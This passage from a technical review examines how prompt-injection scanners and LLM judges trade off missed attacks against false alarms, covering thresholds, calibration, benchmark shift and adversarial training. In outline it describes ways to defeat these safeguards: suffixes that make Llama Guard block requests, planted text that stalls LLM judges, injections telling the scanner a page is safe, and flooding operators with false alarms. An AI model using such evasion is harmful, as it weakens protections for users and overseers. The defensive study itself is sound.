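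These differences are uncertain because the 1 percent limit allows only about three false alarms in 339 texts, so a few high-scoring harmless texts determine the result. DeBERTa's rate of 35 percent had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across the three versions. The study's test on held-out data from its training sources is even less informative at this limit because it had only 40 harmless texts, so a single false alarm is 2.5 percent.

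In the Qualifire results, which are steadier, none of the four classifiers caught more than 12 percent of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The classifiers had little training data, some of it harmful requests rather than injections, so better-trained ones might do better. On the other hand, the researchers read these rates off each test set's own ROC curve, while a developer has to choose the threshold before knowing how the texts will score.

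The study also tested Protect AI's classifier without retraining it. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, the classifier caught 33 percent of the Qualifire attacks, more than any classifier in the table. On the NotInject test, it caught one attack out of 339.

### When attacks are rare

A false-positive rate of 1 percent can produce far more false alarms than real detections, because most texts in an ordinary application are harmless. Suppose an application scans a million texts a day, of which 100 are attacks, using a scanner with a true-positive rate of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The scanner catches 90 attacks. It also flags 1 percent of the 999,900 harmless texts, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or 0.9 percent, are real.

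The share of alarms that are real is called precision. If π is the share of all texts that are attacks, then

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

When very few texts are attacks, precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate. Catching all 100 attacks instead of 90 would raise precision only from 0.9 to 1.0 percent, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1 percent would raise it to 8 percent. For half the alarms to be real, the scanner could flag only about one in 11,000 harmless texts.

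The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about intrusion detection systems, which search computer and network records for signs of a break-in. He argued that because intrusions are so rare among the recorded events, such a system is limited by how well it suppresses false alarms rather than by how well it recognizes intrusions.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, made the same calculation for two classifiers they had trained. The better one flagged only about 1 percent of ordinary harmless prompts. Its precision would be 89 percent if one text in ten were an attack, 43 percent at one in 100, and 7 percent at one in 1,000.

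Whether low precision matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person reviews each alarm for one minute, a day's 10,089 alarms take 168 hours. Low precision is much easier to tolerate if the application sends flagged texts to an LLM judge instead. The judge at eBay took 3.9 seconds per text. At that speed, checking the alarms one after another would take about 11 hours, while checking all million texts would take 45 days. The scanner is useful here even though nearly all of its alarms are false, because it reduces the number of texts to check from a million to about 10,000.

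### Choosing a threshold from costs

Standard decision theory gives a rule for setting the threshold. Let p be the probability that a text is an attack, C_FP the cost of a false alarm, and C_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging the text causes a loss only if it is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) · C_FP. Passing it causes a loss only if it is an attack, so the expected cost is p · C_FN. Flagging costs no more than passing when

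(1 − p) · C_FP ≤ p · C_FN

which is the same as

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The common default of 0.5 is therefore right only if both errors cost the same. If blocking a harmless text costs $10 and missing an attack costs $5,000, the threshold should be about 0.002. The cost of a miss is an average over all missed attacks, including those that fail against the protected model. For example, it would be $5,000 if one missed attack in ten succeeded and each success cost $50,000.

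The rule needs probabilities calibrated to the application's own traffic, and a scanner's scores rarely are. Developers often train classifiers on roughly equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts. Suppose a classifier calibrated on such a mixture gives a text a score of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1 that it is an attack. If the application receives 9,999 harmless texts for every attack, and both kinds of text are otherwise like those in the mixture, the developer must divide those odds by 9,999. The odds fall to 1 to 101, so p is about 0.01.

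That is still above 0.002, so the application should flag the text even though about 99 in 100 such alarms will be false. Low precision can be the right choice when a missed attack does far more harm than a false alarm.

The rule can also be expressed as a slope on the ROC curve. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as each extra percentage point of false positives adds at least this many percentage points of true positives:

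(1 − π) · C_FP / (π · C_FN)

With 100 attacks in a million texts and the costs above, the result is 20. Scanner B should therefore flag only the 70 percent of attacks that score higher than any harmless text, because going further would add just 0.3 points of detection for each point of false alarms. The 30 missed attacks would cost $150,000 a day. Scanner A does best at a false-positive rate of 4 percent, where it catches every attack but its false alarms cost about $400,000 a day. Without a scanner, the attacks would cost $500,000 a day, so scanner B saves $350,000 and scanner A only about $100,000, even though A has the higher AUROC.

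A developer who can send uncertain texts to a reviewer needs two thresholds, as in the pipeline that eBay tested. If a review costs C_R and is always correct, it is cheaper than either passing or blocking the text when p lies between C_R / C_FN and 1 − C_R / C_FP. At $1 per review, the application would pass texts with p below 0.0002, block those with p above 0.9, and send the rest for review.

These threshold formulas treat each text separately, which makes them less reliable against attackers. Someone who finds an injection that passes can send it again, so one missed attack may lead to many. The harm from each kind of error is also hard to estimate, especially for rare and serious attacks. A scanner's calibration can also fail when its traffic changes.

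### Harmless texts that score like attacks

A single false-positive rate also hides large differences between kinds of harmless text. Li and colleagues created NotInject to measure over-defense, the flagging of harmless text as an attack, which they attribute to classifiers' reliance on vocabulary. They used a language model to write harmless texts containing words common in attacks, and they acknowledge that the set may underestimate over-defense on realistic prompts.

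For PIDS-Bench, published in September 2026, Shire and Kim assembled 1,472 harmless but difficult English prompts. They took 872 from three public collections of instructions and conversations that people had written for other purposes, choosing prompts about topics such as security, system prompts or how models behave. They wrote the other 600 themselves to resemble attacks, in categories such as security education and role-play. A second person, who didn't know the original labels, judged whether 200 of the prompts were harmless and agreed with the labels on 199.

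The researchers trained three classifiers on about 27,000 prompts, slightly more than half of them injections, and also tested four existing models. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that each one flagged at its default threshold, along with its F1 score on ordinary test prompts. F1 combines precision and the true-positive rate, and a perfect score is 1.

| Scanner | F1, ordinary prompts | Flagged, from public collections | Flagged, written for the test |
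|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, trained for the study | 0.988 | 31% | 48% |
| DistilBERT, trained for the study | 0.983 | 46% | 48% |
| Word frequencies, trained for the study | 0.966 | 46% | 33% |
| Protect AI v2 | 0.904 | 8% | 41% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 83% | 77% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.569 | 24% | 10% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.539 | 10% | 22% |

The DeBERTa classifier flagged only 1.2 percent of harmless ordinary prompts, but nearly a third of the difficult prompts from public collections. The F1 comparison favors the three classifiers trained for the study because their test prompts came from the same sources as their training data.

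Shire and Kim conclude that the scanners most specialized in injection over-block the most. The table only partly supports this. Protect AI's classifier is an injection detector, but it flagged the smallest share of prompts from public collections, less than Llama Guard 3, which screens for harmful content in general. Most of its over-defense comes from the prompts written for the test, which it flagged at a high rate.

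A scanner's false-positive rate in an actual application depends on how much of the traffic resembles the difficult prompts, so these figures don't predict it. If such prompts made up 2 percent of harmless traffic, the DeBERTa classifier's false-positive rate would rise from 1.2 to 1.8 percent. The rate would be about 16 percent at a company whose staff discuss security in half their messages.

### Can a different threshold fix it?

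Shire and Kim tried every threshold from 0 to 1 on the three classifiers they had trained, using five training runs for each. No threshold in any run gave an F1 score of at least 0.95 while flagging no more than 10 percent of the difficult prompts from public collections. With the F1 score kept at 0.95 or above, the lowest average share of these prompts flagged was 23 percent for DeBERTa, 24 percent for the word-frequency classifier and 28 percent for DistilBERT.

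In one of the DeBERTa runs, 63 percent of the difficult prompts scored 0.1 or less and 32 percent scored 0.9 or more. Only about 5 percent fell in between, so raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would clear hardly any of the wrongly flagged prompts. For the same reason, the threshold with the best F1 score varied from 0.01 to 0.904 across training runs with little effect on the errors.

The two targets are partly a matter of choice. The F1 score depends on how common attacks are in the test, and here they made up more than half of the prompts. A developer who faces few attacks and finds false alarms disruptive might accept a lower F1 score. DistilBERT could meet the 10 percent limit on the full set of difficult prompts while catching 79 percent of attacks, but only with a threshold the researchers chose using those same prompts.

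Recalibrating the scores doesn't improve this trade-off either. Shire and Kim used temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw output by a constant to make it less overconfident. This roughly halved the calibration error but left the false-positive rate unchanged. Rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, so the ROC curve stays the same too. Calibration helps a developer choose a point on that curve, but the curve determines the detection rate at each false-positive limit. This casts doubt on the suggestion in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* that poor calibration largely explains low detection rates under strict false-positive limits.

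### What the classifiers react to

Vocabulary causes some of the false alarms. Words such as "tool", "disregard" and "system" had some of the largest weights in the word-frequency classifier. A request for help writing a system prompt that resists role hijacking scored 0.85. Shire and Kim also tested a simple list of keywords and patterns, which caught 3.5 percent of attacks but flagged 23 percent of the difficult harmless prompts.

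The form of a prompt also affects whether DeBERTa flags it. Among the prompts from public collections, DeBERTa flagged 59 percent of those that asked the model to play a role, imagine a situation or run a command, compared with 25 percent of the rest. Such requests are common in both ordinary use and attacks. After the researchers accounted for form, a prompt's source still had an effect, though a smaller one than form.

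Formatting could be a particular problem for agents, because their tools often return data in a format called JSON. When the researchers placed a sample of the difficult harmless prompts inside JSON, DeBERTa flagged 72 percent of them, compared with 38 percent of the full set in its original form. DistilBERT and the word-frequency classifier also each flagged about a quarter of harmless legal passages from the European Court of Human Rights, although DistilBERT's rate varied greatly between training runs.

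### Training on difficult harmless texts

A natural remedy is to train the classifier on more harmless texts that look like attacks. Shire and Kim wrote 419 such texts, none of which appeared in the tests, and retrained both neural classifiers with them.

| Share of harmless prompts flagged | DeBERTa, before | DeBERTa, after | DistilBERT, before | DistilBERT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for the test | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
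| From public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The retraining almost eliminated false alarms on the prompts the researchers had written for the test, but it made no real difference to DeBERTa's errors on the public prompts. DistilBERT made somewhat fewer errors on them, though with only five training runs the change could be due to chance. A developer who tested the retrained classifiers only on the researchers' own prompts would wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

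The likely reason is that the new training prompts resembled the test prompts that the same researchers had written. The classifiers seem to have learned to recognize that style rather than the difference between discussing an attack and carrying one out. The rate on public prompts showed no clear trend as the number of new training prompts rose from 100 to 419. The F1 score stayed the same on ordinary prompts but fell slightly for both classifiers on specialized text, such as legal and medical prompts.

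Such training might still work. Shire and Kim say that training on difficult prompts from public collections, which they didn't try, might close the gap. An application's false alarms would be an obvious source of such prompts, since they come from its own traffic. But someone would have to check them first to avoid training the classifier to treat real attacks as harmless.

### False alarms as an attack

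An attacker can also cause false alarms on purpose. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, called this a denial-of-service attack, which stops legitimate users from using a system. The safeguards they tested screen for harmful content rather than prompt injection. In their most successful case, an attacker with access to the safeguard's weights added about 30 harmless-looking characters to the template that a user's software attached to each request. Llama Guard 3 then blocked more than 97 percent of the user's requests.

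The attacker in this scenario needs considerable access, such as the ability to change files on the user's computer or trick the user into installing a malicious template. Someone with that access could often do more damage in other ways, but Zhang and colleagues point out that blocked requests are less conspicuous than software that stops working.

Injection scanners are more exposed because they are built to read text from outsiders. An attacker may be able to get harmless text blocked without causing a false alarm. If someone adds a real injection to a page that others have written, the scanner is right to flag it, but an application that blocks the whole page also loses the harmless parts. Removing only the flagged segment would limit the damage.

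Scanning more kinds of input can increase false alarms. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of guardrails for models that accept images, found that inspecting the images too closed a gap in protection but led the guardrail to refuse more harmless requests. According to the study, an adversary who can't make such a system answer a harmful request may still be able to make it refuse harmless ones.

Attackers can also block work by delaying the verdict. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted text that made LLM judges write extremely long analyses before reaching a decision. They tested this on an agent that carried out ten tasks in an online shop, with a judge checking each action. The attack increased the average time per check from 1.3 seconds to 35 seconds.

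A developer who sets a time limit on safety checks must choose between more false alarms and more missed attacks. When the researchers set a limit of 30 seconds and blocked any action whose check ran out of time, the application blocked 34 of 55 actions, and the agent completed three tasks, compared with five without the attack. When they allowed those actions, the agent completed six tasks but submitted a payment without a finished safety check. Ten tasks are too few to measure the effect on completion precisely, but the number of blocked actions shows that the attack worked.

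The effects can spread to other users. In a test where several agents shared one judge, one affected agent kept the others waiting for about two minutes. An encoder classifier isn't open to this attack because it generates no text, but placing one in front of the judge may not help. The injection classifier that Zhou and colleagues tried scored the planted text below 0.001.

Deliberate false alarms could also help an attacker get past a scanner later. A team that already receives 10,000 alarms a day might respond to thousands more by raising the threshold or logging flagged texts instead of blocking them. Either change would let more attacks through. None of these studies tested how people running a scanner would respond.

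## What happens to a threshold when the attacks change

A developer knows a threshold's error rates only on the texts used to choose it. Suppose a developer scores 1,000 harmless prompts and sets the threshold so that ten of them reach it, a false-positive rate of 1 percent. On other harmless texts, the rate could be 0.1 percent or 40 percent, depending on how they score. The false-negative rate is even less certain, because the developer didn't use any attacks to set the threshold.

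Scores differ between datasets partly because a classifier learns incidental features of its training data along with the features of an attack. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers on the internal activity of a language model as it processed texts from 18 public datasets, then retrained them with each dataset left out in turn. One dataset consists of harmless Enron emails. A classifier trained on other Enron emails flagged 0.8 percent of them, while one trained without any flagged 17.4 percent. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another.

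Many of these datasets contain only attacks or only harmless texts, so a classifier can label a text correctly by recognizing which dataset it came from. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify a text's dataset, and it was right 96.6 percent of the time.

Attacks also change over time, even when nobody is trying to beat the scanner. In 2023, people shared jailbreaks on public websites, and new ones replaced old ones. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on the first month of such data and left it unchanged. Its false-negative rate rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent over nine months. The researchers assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or didn't adapt to it.

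In most uses of machine learning, the data shifts by accident, but an attacker has a reason to shift it deliberately, because a scanner is most likely to miss the texts least like the attacks its developer collected. A developer should therefore expect the attacks that matter to differ from the test set.

### One threshold, five collections

Biswas measured how much the error rates of three scanners vary across five collections when each scanner's threshold stays fixed. He set each threshold so that 1 percent of 399 harmless direct prompts exceeded it. The thresholds were very low, between 0.004 and 0.028. The table gives the share of attacks each scanner missed and the share of harmless texts it flagged.

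| Collection | Protect AI v2: missed | Flagged | Prompt Guard 2 (86M): missed | Flagged | Prompt Guard 2 (22M): missed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompts, used to set the threshold | 55% | 1% | 53% | 1% | 84% | 1% |
| Jailbreaks | 14% | 1% | 1% | 17% | 8% | 20% |
| Documents with harmful instructions | 65% | 40% | 22% | 15% | 90% | 3% |
| Documents with harmless-looking instructions | 69% | 40% | 69% | 15% | 97% | 3% |
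| NotInject (no attacks) | n/a | 46% | n/a | 19% | n/a | 13% |

The false-negative rate ranges from 1 to 97 percent. Changing attacks don't explain all the misses, since the scanners already missed more than half of the attacks in the collection used to set their thresholds. All three scanners did much better on the jailbreak collection, whose attacks resemble those their makers trained them to catch. But both versions of Prompt Guard 2 also flagged at least 17 percent of the harmless prompts in that collection, so their thresholds were too low for it.

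Biswas also set a new threshold for each collection using its own harmless texts, again allowing 1 percent false alarms. The miss rates rose to between 96 and 100 percent on documents with harmless-looking instructions. On those with harmful instructions, the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 68 percent of attacks, up from 22 percent. The original thresholds had caught some of these attacks only by flagging many harmless documents as well.

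An LLM judge failed differently from the encoders. With a threshold set on the same direct prompts, it missed 81 percent of the harmless-looking instructions in documents but flagged only 0.1 percent of the harmless documents. It still ranked most attacks above most harmless texts, with an AUROC of 0.909, so a lower threshold should help. The encoders need better training because their scores barely separate attacks from harmless texts.

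A developer can't easily predict which attack collections the scanners will handle poorly. To measure how different the collections were, Biswas trained a program to tell the original attacks from those in each of the other three. It separated all three almost perfectly, including the jailbreaks that the scanners handled well.

### How confident the misses are

A missed attack could score just below the threshold or close to zero. Biswas measures this with severity, the average of 1 minus the score over the missed attacks:

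S = (1 / |M|) Σ (1 − pᵢ)

M is the set of missed attacks, |M| is their number, and pᵢ is the score of attack i. If the missed attacks all score 0.001, severity is 0.999. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every scanner and collection with enough missed attacks to measure it.

This result follows partly from how severity is defined. A missed attack scores below the threshold t by definition, so severity is always above 1 − t, or above 0.996 for a threshold of 0.004. Biswas acknowledges this and reports that the missed attacks scored roughly 0.001 to 0.007 on average, below the thresholds by a factor of two to thirty.

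The eBay test is better evidence because its threshold was 0.5, so the severity of a missed attack could have been as low as 0.5. Lan and colleagues report that the attacks the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed in that test had an average score of 0.011, which is a severity of 0.989.

A standard check of calibration can overlook such misses. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts texts into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with the share of its texts that are attacks. It then averages the gaps, weighted by the number of texts in each bin. If yᵢ is 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless text, and N is the total number of texts, this works out as

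ECE = (1/N) Σ_b |Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)|

where the outer sum runs over the bins and the inner one over the texts in a bin. A missed attack changes one inner sum by 1 − pᵢ, which is at most 1. If a scanner misses m attacks, they can therefore add at most m/N to the error. As the number of harmless texts grows, m/N approaches zero. If the scanner's other scores are accurate, so does the whole error. Severity stays the same, because harmless texts don't enter into it.

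In an extreme case, a program gives a score of 0 to all of the million texts in a stream, 100 of which are attacks. Its calibration error is 0.0001, which is almost perfect, but it misses every attack, and each miss has a severity of 1.

Biswas found a milder version of this in the larger Prompt Guard 2. On documents with harmful instructions, its calibration error was 0.062 overall but 0.907 on the attacks alone. Attacks made up 60 of the 838 texts, and 0.907 × 60/838 is about 0.065, so the overall error comes mostly from the attacks and is low because most of the texts were harmless.

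The error of 0.907 on attacks alone means the attacks scored only 0.093 on average. At most 19 percent of them can have scored 0.5 or more, so the default threshold of 0.5 would have missed at least 81 percent. The error does not by itself show that the scanner was miscalibrated, because a calibrated scanner can also have a large error on attacks. If one in five texts with a score of 0.2 is an attack, the score is exactly right, but each of those attacks is still 0.8 away from 1.

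### Lowering the threshold or rescaling the scores

Lan and colleagues tested four systems at eBay on 47,611 texts. The systems were the two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, the GPT-5.5 judge, and Jev, a model that the company TypeSafe trained to give calibrated probabilities.

| System | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | FNR at 0.5 | FPR at 0.5 | Average score of missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 judge | 0.897 | 8.4% | 17.1% | 13.0% | 0.059 |
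| Jev | 0.871 | 12.5% | 64.9% | 4.8% | 0.163 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.757 | 1.2% | 93.2% | 10.0% | 0.011 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.714 | 0.9% | 90.8% | 14.3% | 0.017 |

A classifier that scored texts at random would catch 1 percent of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, so neither version of Prompt Guard 2 did meaningfully better than chance at that rate. The test was hard because nearly all of the harmless texts came from PIDS-Bench, which includes prompts that resemble attacks.

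The last column shows why a modestly lower threshold wouldn't catch most of the missed attacks. If their average score is 0.011, at most 11 percent of them can score 0.1 or more. Lowering the larger Prompt Guard 2's threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 would therefore leave at least 83 percent of all attacks undetected.

In their own tests, Shire and Kim lowered a threshold much further, taking Protect AI's classifier from 0.5 to 0.002. The share of ordinary attacks it caught rose from 86 to 91 percent, but the share of difficult harmless prompts it flagged also rose, from 22 to 32 percent. That may still be worthwhile where a missed attack does far more harm than a false alarm.

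Another option is to correct the scores by temperature scaling, the method that Shire and Kim used. It divides z, the difference between a classifier's raw numbers for "malicious" and "benign", by a constant T. The developer finds T by testing which value makes the probabilities fit a labeled sample best. The new score is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

A text with a score of 0.01 has a z of about −4.6. If T is 5, z/T is −0.92 and the new score is 0.29, which looks far less certain. But the scores stay in the same order, so the ROC curve doesn't change. A z of zero also stays at zero, so the same texts score above 0.5 as before.

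In the eBay test, the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed the same 39,119 attacks after rescaling, though their average score rose from 0.011 to 0.287. With a T of 5, a threshold of 0.25 on the rescaled scores would flag the same texts as a threshold of 0.004 on the original scores, so lowering the threshold from the default to 0.25 is a bigger change than it might seem.

The rescaled probabilities were also poorly calibrated. The larger Prompt Guard 2's calibration error fell from 0.821 to 0.571, but a program that scored every text at 0.5 would have had an error of 0.382, because 88.2 percent of the texts were attacks. Jev's error of 0.541 was also higher than that. The correction for shift probably fell short because the sample used to choose T differed from the test texts. Lan and colleagues conclude that developers need to check calibration on their own workload instead of inferring it from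 how a model was trained.

### Sending uncertain texts to a reviewer

In the eBay pipeline, the GPT-5.5 judge reviewed the texts the scanner was least certain about. Lan and colleagues measured what share of all texts the judge had to review for the whole system to miss at most 1 percent of attacks. The share was 91.9 percent with the larger Prompt Guard 2, 92.5 percent with the smaller one and 92.6 percent with Jev. At those shares, the system also flagged between 40.6 and 45.8 percent of harmless texts.

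The number of attacks in the sample explains much of the first result. The sample had 41,981 attacks, so the system could miss only 419. The larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 39,119 at a threshold of 0.5, so at least 38,700 of those, or 81 percent of the sample, had to go to the judge.

Jev missed 27,231 attacks, so referring 56 percent of the texts could have been enough if the system had picked exactly the right ones. It had to refer 92.6 percent because it refers uncertain texts first, and the attacks Jev confidently missed come near the end, among the harmless texts. Biswas had predicted that a system relying on a scanner's own confidence wouldn't refer the misses that matter most.

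The false alarms mostly result from how the researchers set the judge's threshold. At 0.5, the judge missed far too many attacks to reach the 1 percent target, so they lowered the threshold to 0.053. In a separate sample of 1,000 texts, the judge then missed no attacks but flagged 98.6 percent of the harmless texts.

These figures don't predict how many texts an ordinary application would have to send for review. Nearly nine in ten texts in the sample were attacks, mostly from BIPIA. The researchers also used the test results to find the points at which the system reached its target, whereas a developer would have to choose them in advance.

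The researchers' cost example shows how much the mix of harmless and malicious texts matters. With costs of 1 for a false alarm, 100 for a miss and 0.5 for a review, the system with the larger Prompt Guard 2 had a cost of 1.39 per text. Blocking every text without scanning would have cost only 0.12 per text, because so few of the texts were harmless. Blocking every text would make an application unusable if almost all its texts were harmless.

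### Why published figures disagree

The same scanner can look excellent or useless depending on the test. The table compares results for the larger Prompt Guard 2, starting with Meta's own figure.

| Source | Attacks tested | Harmless texts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | direct jailbreaks, private benchmark | 1% | 97.5% |
| Biswas | jailbreaks | 17% | 99% |
| Fomin | jailbreaks | 0.4% | 48.5% |
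| Biswas | direct injections | 1% | 47% |
| Fomin | indirect injections | 0.4% | 37% |
| Lan and colleagues | mostly indirect injections | 1% | 1.2% |

Even when counting only jailbreaks, the scanner caught 99 percent of them in one independent test and 48.5 percent in the other. The tests used different collections and thresholds, and the one with the higher catch rate also had about 40 times as many false alarms.

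Outsiders often can't check a maker's figures. Shire and Kim point out that the published results for Protect AI's classifier and another detector, DeBERTa-PI, come from private test sets. Goehausen and Sousa (2026) add in *Gate AI* that many published evaluations don't disclose the threshold or the false-positive rate, and that many tune the threshold separately for each dataset. Separate tuning makes a scanner look better than it will in use, where it has only one threshold.

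Goehausen and Sousa, evaluating their own company's scanner, chose one threshold for 16 public benchmarks, with a false-positive rate of at most 1 percent. To compare it with a competitor's scanner, they adjusted their scanner's threshold to match the competitor's published false-positive rate. This is fairer than comparing different points on two ROC curves, but the match is only as reliable as the published rate. If the competitor measured that rate on harmless texts that were easier to classify, the two scanners still aren't being compared under the same conditions.

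Testing a classifier on new texts from the datasets it was trained on isn't enough either. Fomin's main classifier had an AUROC of 0.996 on such texts, but 0.912 when each test dataset was new to it. On one dataset, accuracy fell from 94.5 to 69.1 percent. Leaving whole datasets out of training makes the test stricter, but it doesn't include an attacker who adapts to the classifier.

### Curated prompts and real users

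The harmless texts a developer uses to set the threshold matter as much as the attacks. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on jailbreak detectors, most of which monitor a language model's internal activity. The researchers set thresholds that allowed 5 percent false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied those thresholds to harmless prompts that real users had sent to chatbots.

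A detector called MTK flagged between 11.6 and 27.2 percent of the real prompts in the ToxicChat collection, depending on which model it protected. The threshold was set using only 200 prompts, so chance alone could raise the rate to about 9 percent, but most results were higher. On a second collection of real prompts, the false-positive rate exceeded 5 percent in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model.

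Setting the threshold on real prompts instead brought the false alarm rate back to about 5 percent, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. The next table shows this for a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, with detection rates averaged over 12 kinds of jailbreak.

| Protected model | Real prompts flagged, Dolly threshold | Jailbreaks caught, Dolly threshold | Jailbreaks caught, real-user threshold |
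|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

A developer who tested only on curated prompts would have expected to catch 95 percent of jailbreaks on Llama 2 with 5 percent false alarms. In use, they could have achieved either rate, but not both. Sample size doesn't explain the difference, because MTK had fewer false alarms with a threshold set on an equally small sample of real prompts. A more likely cause is that this classifier and MTK both had other Dolly prompts among their reference examples, which gave Dolly prompts unusually low scores and led to a threshold that was too low for prompts from other sources.

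These results concern jailbreaks, and the attackers did not try to evade the detectors. An injection scanner has the same problem if its developer sets the threshold using tidy sample documents and then runs the scanner on customers' email. The remedy is to set the threshold using harmless texts from the application itself and recheck it when the traffic changes. This controls the false alarms, but the developer still has to measure how many attacks the scanner catches at that threshold.

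A small change in the threshold can greatly change the detection rate. For one kind of jailbreak on Llama 2, MTK caught 11 percent of attacks when it flagged 5.4 percent of harmless prompts, and all of them when it flagged 7.6 percent. The missed attacks had nearly identical scores just below the threshold, so lowering it slightly was enough to catch them. This would not work for attacks that a classifier confidently scores as harmless. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the detection rate separately for each kind of attack, along with the false-positive rate on realistic traffic.

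## Training scanners to resist attack

Lowering the threshold can't catch attacks that a scanner scores as almost certainly harmless, so a developer has to retrain the scanner to give them higher scores. One way is to add known attacks to the training data. Another is to generate new attacks against the current version of the scanner during training, then train it on the ones it misses.

### Fixed attacks and generated attacks

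In ordinary training, the developer minimizes the scanner's average loss on a fixed collection of texts. For an attack x, the loss is often −ln s(x), where s(x) is the scanner's score. A low average can hide an attack that the scanner misses. Suppose the collection contains 100 versions of one attack, and the scanner scores 99 of them at 0.99 and the last at 0.01. The average loss is 0.056, about the same as if every version had scored 0.95. But an attacker needs only the last version, which has a loss of 4.6.

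Training with an attacker in the loop, called adversarial training, replaces the average over versions with the worst version:

min_θ [ E_c ℓ(s_θ(c), 0) + E_z max_{x ∈ A(z)} ℓ(s_θ(x), 1) ]

- θ stands for the scanner's weights, and s_θ is the score they produce
- c is a harmless text and z is an attacker's goal, such as stealing a password
- A(z) is the set of attacks with that goal that the training attacker can produce
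- ℓ is the loss, where the correct answer is 0 for harmless text and 1 for an attack
- E is an average, over harmless texts in the first term and over goals in the second

DataSentinel's objective has the same structure. The first term limits false alarms. Every text in A(z) must also be a real attack. Otherwise, the attacker could produce a high loss by writing harmless text, and the scanner would learn to flag it.

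The maximum covers only the texts in A(z). A text outside that set never affects the loss, so the scanner will catch it only if it resembles texts inside the set. The set depends on which model writes the attacks, what instructions it has and where it can place its text. Even inside the set, an attacker with a few tries per goal will miss some of the worst texts.

Nasr and colleagues point out that image classifiers trained on attacks prepared in advance quickly failed against new ones. Training against an attacker that generated new attacks during the process gave real protection, but only against the kinds of attack it used. They found that training on fixed attacks works no better for language models. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, while the researchers' adaptive search succeeded 96 percent of the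 time. Meta SecAlign's developers also relied on training with fixed attacks, although it is a protected model rather than a scanner.

*CoDeL* (2026), which also defends agents directly, shows how quickly a fixed set of attacks stops being useful for training. When the agent trained against AgentDojo's static attacks, their success rate fell from 40.4 to 4.5 percent within three rounds, which left the agent little to learn from. When it trained against an attacker that kept improving, the rate fell more slowly, from 29.4 to 3.2 percent over ten rounds. The final rates aren't comparable, because each run measured success against a different attacker.

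### WARD

*WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the most thorough attempt to train an injection scanner this way. The scanner, also called WARD, protects agents that operate websites. It is a generative model, so it is closer to an LLM judge than to an encoder classifier, and it comes in two small sizes, 0.8 and 2 billion parameters. At each step it receives the user's task, the page's text and a screenshot, then writes a short analysis and a verdict.

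The researchers first trained WARD on 177,585 examples from 709 web addresses and 10 simulated platforms, such as email and social media. They had Gemini 3 Flash write text to insert into the pages. Many pages appear with both a malicious and a harmless insertion, so WARD couldn't do well by flagging all text that looked inserted. In a second stage, they added 10,500 attacks that included claims to the scanner that the page was safe, and as many harmless examples.

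The third stage has two loops. In the inner loop, Gemini 3 Flash receives a page, the user's task, an attack goal and notes on earlier attempts, and writes an attack. The same model, with different instructions, then checks that the text serves the goal and could plausibly divert an agent, which keeps harmless texts out of A(z). If an attack meets both conditions and WARD fails to flag it, it is added to the training data. The attacker gets five tries per case and stops after ten successes per site.

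In the outer loop, the researchers retrain WARD on these successful attacks and on harmless pages, rewarding it for the right verdict and for correctly locating the injection. They ran three cycles on 53 sites, so the loop added at most 1,590 attacks, less than 1 percent of the number of examples in the first stage.

Cao and colleagues compared WARD with 25 baselines: six commercial models, six open general-purpose models, six general safety scanners and seven injection scanners. The table shows some of the results, with false-positive rates calculated from the precision and detection rates they reported on their own test set of 1,500 attacks and 1,500 harmless pages. VPI-Bench is an outside benchmark whose attacks appear in screenshots and sometimes also in the page's text.

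| Scanner | Attacks caught, own test | Harmless pages flagged, own test | Attacks caught, VPI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARD (0.8B) | 99.6% | 0.9% | 100% |
| WARD (2B) | 99.7% | 1.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.5% | 3.8% | 93.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.4% | 16.5% | 95.4% |
| WebAgentGuard (8B) | 85.2% | 1.3% | 78.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 9.4% | 0% | 7.5% |

WARD also caught every attack in three other outside benchmarks. These tests are static, and three of the four outside benchmarks can't measure false alarms because they contain no harmless pages.

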